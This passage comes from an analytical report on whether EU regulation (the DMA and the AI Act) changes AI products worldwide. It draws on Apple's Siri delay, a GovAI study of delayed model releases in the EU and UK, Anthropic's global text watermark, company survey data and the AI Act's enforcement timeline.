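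The Trusted System Agent is better evidence than the delay because it shows how Apple planned to comply. According to Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won't Engage* (2026), Apple described its proposal as specific to the EU. Apple did not offer to open iPhones to rival assistants worldwide, so even a successful negotiation would probably have produced one version for the EU and another for everyone else.

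Apple had good reason to prefer this even if the second version was expensive. Suppose that in the earlier invented example, selling the compliant version worldwide costs the firm 15 of its revenue outside the EU instead of 5, because it gives up an advantage over competitors there. One global version then yields 81, while two versions still yield 96 − F, where F is the cost of maintaining the second, so the firm will keep two versions unless F exceeds 15. Rules that make a company share something valuable with its rivals are therefore less likely to spread than rules that only change how it builds a product.

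Siegmann and Anderljung expected little de facto effect from the DMA for much the same reason, so Apple's conduct fits their forecast. It is weaker evidence about their prediction for rules on how companies train models, because Apple's dispute with the Commission is about access to the phone. Apple could add an intermediary for Europe without training a separate model.

The Commission has not designated the Apple Watch's operating system, but Siri AI on the Watch depends on the iPhone, so European owners lost it there as well. This is technical non-divisibility of the kind Bradford described, except that the effect spread between Apple devices within the EU and did not extend to Watches sold outside it.

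## How often AI models are withheld, and which EU rules firms follow worldwide

The delays to Bard, Llama and Siri AI became well known because people in Europe noticed what they were missing. Models that reach Europe on time don't get that attention, so the well-known cases can't show how common withholding is.

### A count of 375 releases

In June 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which also produced one of the 2022 forecasts, published *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared release dates in the EU and the UK with those in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

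| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta only | about 26% | about 15% |
| Wait for a model while it ranked as the world's best | 71 days, for the Claude 3 Opus web app | None |

The study counts 68 instances of delay or withholding. Eleven percent of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, which add up to nearly 68, so the total evidently counts a model twice if it was late in both places. The number of different models must then be between 41 and 68. Meta's rate is well above the average, so the other three companies together delayed fewer than 11% of their releases in the EU.

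Some of these delays were partial. Europeans waited 71 days to use Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on the company's website, but developers in the EU could build applications on it as soon as Americans could. Meta's Llama licence excluded European developers but let European consumers use products built with Llama.

Delays became rarer, and the researchers found none among models released publicly in the first five months of 2026. They suggest this is because the companies had grown from research organisations into businesses with compliance staff and more reason to sell widely, and because regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models. But in those months developers also released several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber, only to selected organisations. The figures do not count a European company's lack of access to one of these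 models as a delay.

GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 instances mainly to regulation. It attributes nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing languages, and finds no clear main cause for the other three. Public sources are imperfect evidence of why a product is late. A company with several reasons for a delay may prefer to blame a regulator, as Apple's critics suspect it of doing. Google often gives no reason.

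Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies trained on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or video seem to have faced more trouble than text models. GovAI thinks the EU had more delays than the UK because EU regulators enforced similar law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied. Meta's experience is consistent with this explanation. Markeviciute reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that John Lidiard, one of the study's authors, wants policymakers to weigh such delays when they design and apply AI rules.

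The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed AI releases. They had little chance of finding any, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and covered only the last ten of the study's 96 months. The Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2026, after the study period ended. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the researchers warned enforcement might still create barriers.

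American law can also keep a model out of Europe. In June 2026 US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, which had been widely available, and Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use. Anthropic disabled both for all users worldwide, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. GovAI concluded that American national security concerns might now limit European access more than regulation does.

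### What release dates leave out

A count of models misses features that companies build into phones, search engines and other products. Apple is not among the four companies, so Siri AI could not have appeared in the data. Google's Personal Intelligence isn't a new model, and Google extended it to most of the world except Europe in April 2026, in the middle of the five months with no delayed models. The count also gives a minor update the same weight as a flagship model. The fall to zero shows that developers had stopped holding back models from Europe, but they were still holding back some features built on them.

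Releases that reached the EU on time are not necessarily evidence of a Brussels effect, because release dates don't show whether EU law changed what the company offers elsewhere. A product may have complied with EU law without any changes. The developer may also have accepted the risk of a dispute, or launched separate versions for the EU and other markets on the same day.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

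The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, for example from cyberattacks or biological weapons. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, that sets out how to meet these duties. A company that signs and follows the code can use it to show compliance, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than if it chose its own method.

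The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). Meta must still obey the Act, and despite its objection to the code, it later released Muse Spark in the EU with the required summary of training data.

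A signature shows that a company intends to stay in the EU market, but not whether it changed anything elsewhere. The safety chapter seems most likely to have effects abroad because it concerns the model itself. If a developer retrains a model after tests show that it helps too much with cyberattacks, users outside the EU get the safer version too, unless the developer maintains the old one separately for them.

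It is hard to show that the EU caused the change. Anthropic and OpenAI published their own frameworks for testing dangerous capabilities in 2023, before the Act became law. California passed a law in 2025 that makes large developers report their risk assessments and safety measures, according to Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026). A company that runs the same safety tests for everyone may be following its own policy or Californian law, and the list of companies that signed the code doesn't show whether the code had any influence.

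Summaries of training data benefit people outside the EU more easily, because anyone can read them once they are published. But large developers were slow to provide them. In March 2026, an official said larger companies had been hesitant to share information, including through the mandatory summary, with the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* makes a similar complaint. By August, OpenAI said it was publishing summaries to comply with the Act.

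### Anthropic's worldwide watermark

The best evidence for a de facto effect comes from a different part of the Act, which since 2 August 2026 has required companies that offer generative AI in the EU to mark its output in a way that software can detect. This duty has its own code of practice, with about 190 signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic complies partly by watermarking the text that its Claude models write, using a method it explains in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). A language model writes one word at a time and often has several suitable words to choose from, such as "overcast" or "grey" to describe the weather. A random number normally determines the choice, but with the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine it. Readers can't see the difference, but software with the key can estimate how likely it is that Claude helped to write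 a passage. The method works less well on short passages, or where only one word is correct.

Anthropic said it was introducing the watermark to comply with the AI Act, and applying it globally because it did not yet have a "durable way to scope it by region". By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed watermarking for 19 models, including older ones, wherever the company offers Claude. This is a de facto Brussels effect, since EU law prompted a change that reached people in other markets, and the reason the company gave for applying it globally was non-divisibility.

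The result is somewhat surprising, because Siegmann and Anderljung expected separate versions to be cheapest when they split late in development, and the watermark is added at the last step, as the model generates each word. Anthropic did not explain why it couldn't separate the regions. One likely reason is that a company can usually tell whether a user is in the EU, but not whether a user elsewhere will later send the text there.

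The AI Act can apply to a provider outside the EU when people use its system's output inside the EU (The Brussels Times, *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*). Some of the text that Anthropic marks in America may therefore fall under the Act. Only the marking of other text, such as an email from Boston to Denver, counts as a de facto effect.

Extending the watermark beyond the EU also costs little. Anthropic says it has no practical effect on quality and doesn't make Claude slower or more expensive. In the earlier example, if the compliant version loses the firm no revenue abroad, one global version yields 96 and two versions yield 96 − F, where F is the cost of keeping a second version. The firm therefore chooses one version even if F is small. Opening the iPhone to rival assistants worldwide could have cost Apple far more than extending the watermark costs Anthropic.

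Some customers may still object. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) observed that a press office that uses Claude only to translate or tidy its own writing could get an AI mark on its press release. Anthropic says it will keep evaluating other approaches, and if it finds a reliable way to limit the watermark to Europe, this case could become another example of regional differentiation. Access to the detector already differs a little by region. Anthropic offers it to regulators, journalists and researchers, among others, but the only civil society groups on its list are from the EU.

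Other developers provide weaker evidence. OpenAI's marks focus on images and audio. Google invented the text watermark that Anthropic adapted, and had tested it on users of its Gemini chatbot by 2024. This was well before the EU duty applied, so EU law can't be the only reason for Google's watermarks. In Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026), Amy Worley, a data protection officer at the consultancy Berkeley Research Group, said the notices required by the Act had already spread. If so, Engler was right to expect companies to disclose their use of chatbots worldwide. Worley also said watermarks could help companies defend themselves in court, which would give companies a reason to use watermarks even without the Act.

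### Companies that cite the AI Act

The Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charitable arm of the news and information company, examined what companies publish about AI. It reported that 47% of the companies citing the AI Act were headquartered outside the EU, and called this evidence of a Brussels effect that was "not yet broad-based", according to Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules from Washington* (2026).

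The data cover almost 3,000 companies. The foundation chose more companies from sectors where AI poses greater risks to workers, favoured large employers and valuable companies, and balanced developed and emerging markets. A language model then extracted only explicit statements from each company's reports and policies. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

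The 47% figure represents about 96 companies, or about 3% of those in the data. Only 13% of the companies, about 386, said they followed a formal AI governance framework. Of those, 53%, or about 205, cited the AI Act, and 47% of that group is about 96. About 34 of the 96 (35%) are American.

A company based outside the EU may still have to follow the Act. Hajdari first writes that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but later explains that it binds foreign companies whose systems are used in the EU. Many of the American companies that cite it sell a lot there. A software company in Seattle that mentions the Act may just be describing how it complies in Europe.

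Citing the Act is also weak evidence of what a company does. Only 12.4% of all the companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions. The Brussels Times article, an opinion piece that uses the data to argue for a revived Brussels effect, accepts that mentions in company policies are not the real test of the Act. The foundation's figures are descriptive and come from the first year of its survey, so they can't show whether a company changed its practices after the Act passed. Better evidence would be a company that adopted one of the Act's requirements for its American customers and gave the Act as its reason, as Anthropic did with its watermark. The survey does show that the few companies that follow any framework commonly cite the Act, which could matter later if they build their internal rules around it.

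### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, a year after the duties on developers of general-purpose models began, the Commission gained the power to investigate those developers, order changes and fine them, as Soares (2026) explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most advanced models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

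In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents, including how they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also described an open letter urging EU leaders to follow such requests with evaluations, fines and the removal of models from the market. Developers did not yet know how the Commission would use its stronger powers.

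The best-known AI products missing from the EU this autumn do not appear to have been withheld because of the AI Act. Apple blamed the DMA for the absence of Siri AI, and Google also withholds Personal Intelligence and Gemini Spark from the UK and Switzerland, where the AI Act does not apply as domestic law.

Much of the Act has not yet taken effect. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Developers of general-purpose models already on the market when the duties began generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

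| Part of the AI Act | When companies must comply |
|---|---|
| Newer general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Detectable marks on the output of new AI systems | August 2026 |
| Detectable marks on the output of older AI systems | December 2026 |
| Older general-purpose models | August 2027 |
| High-risk systems that stand alone, such as hiring software | December 2027 |
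| High-risk AI inside products under EU safety rules | August 2028 |

The postponed rules cover regulated products and software that manages workers, two of the areas in which Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect likely or plausible. Companies don't have to meet either set of requirements until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can yet say whether they will follow them outside Europe.
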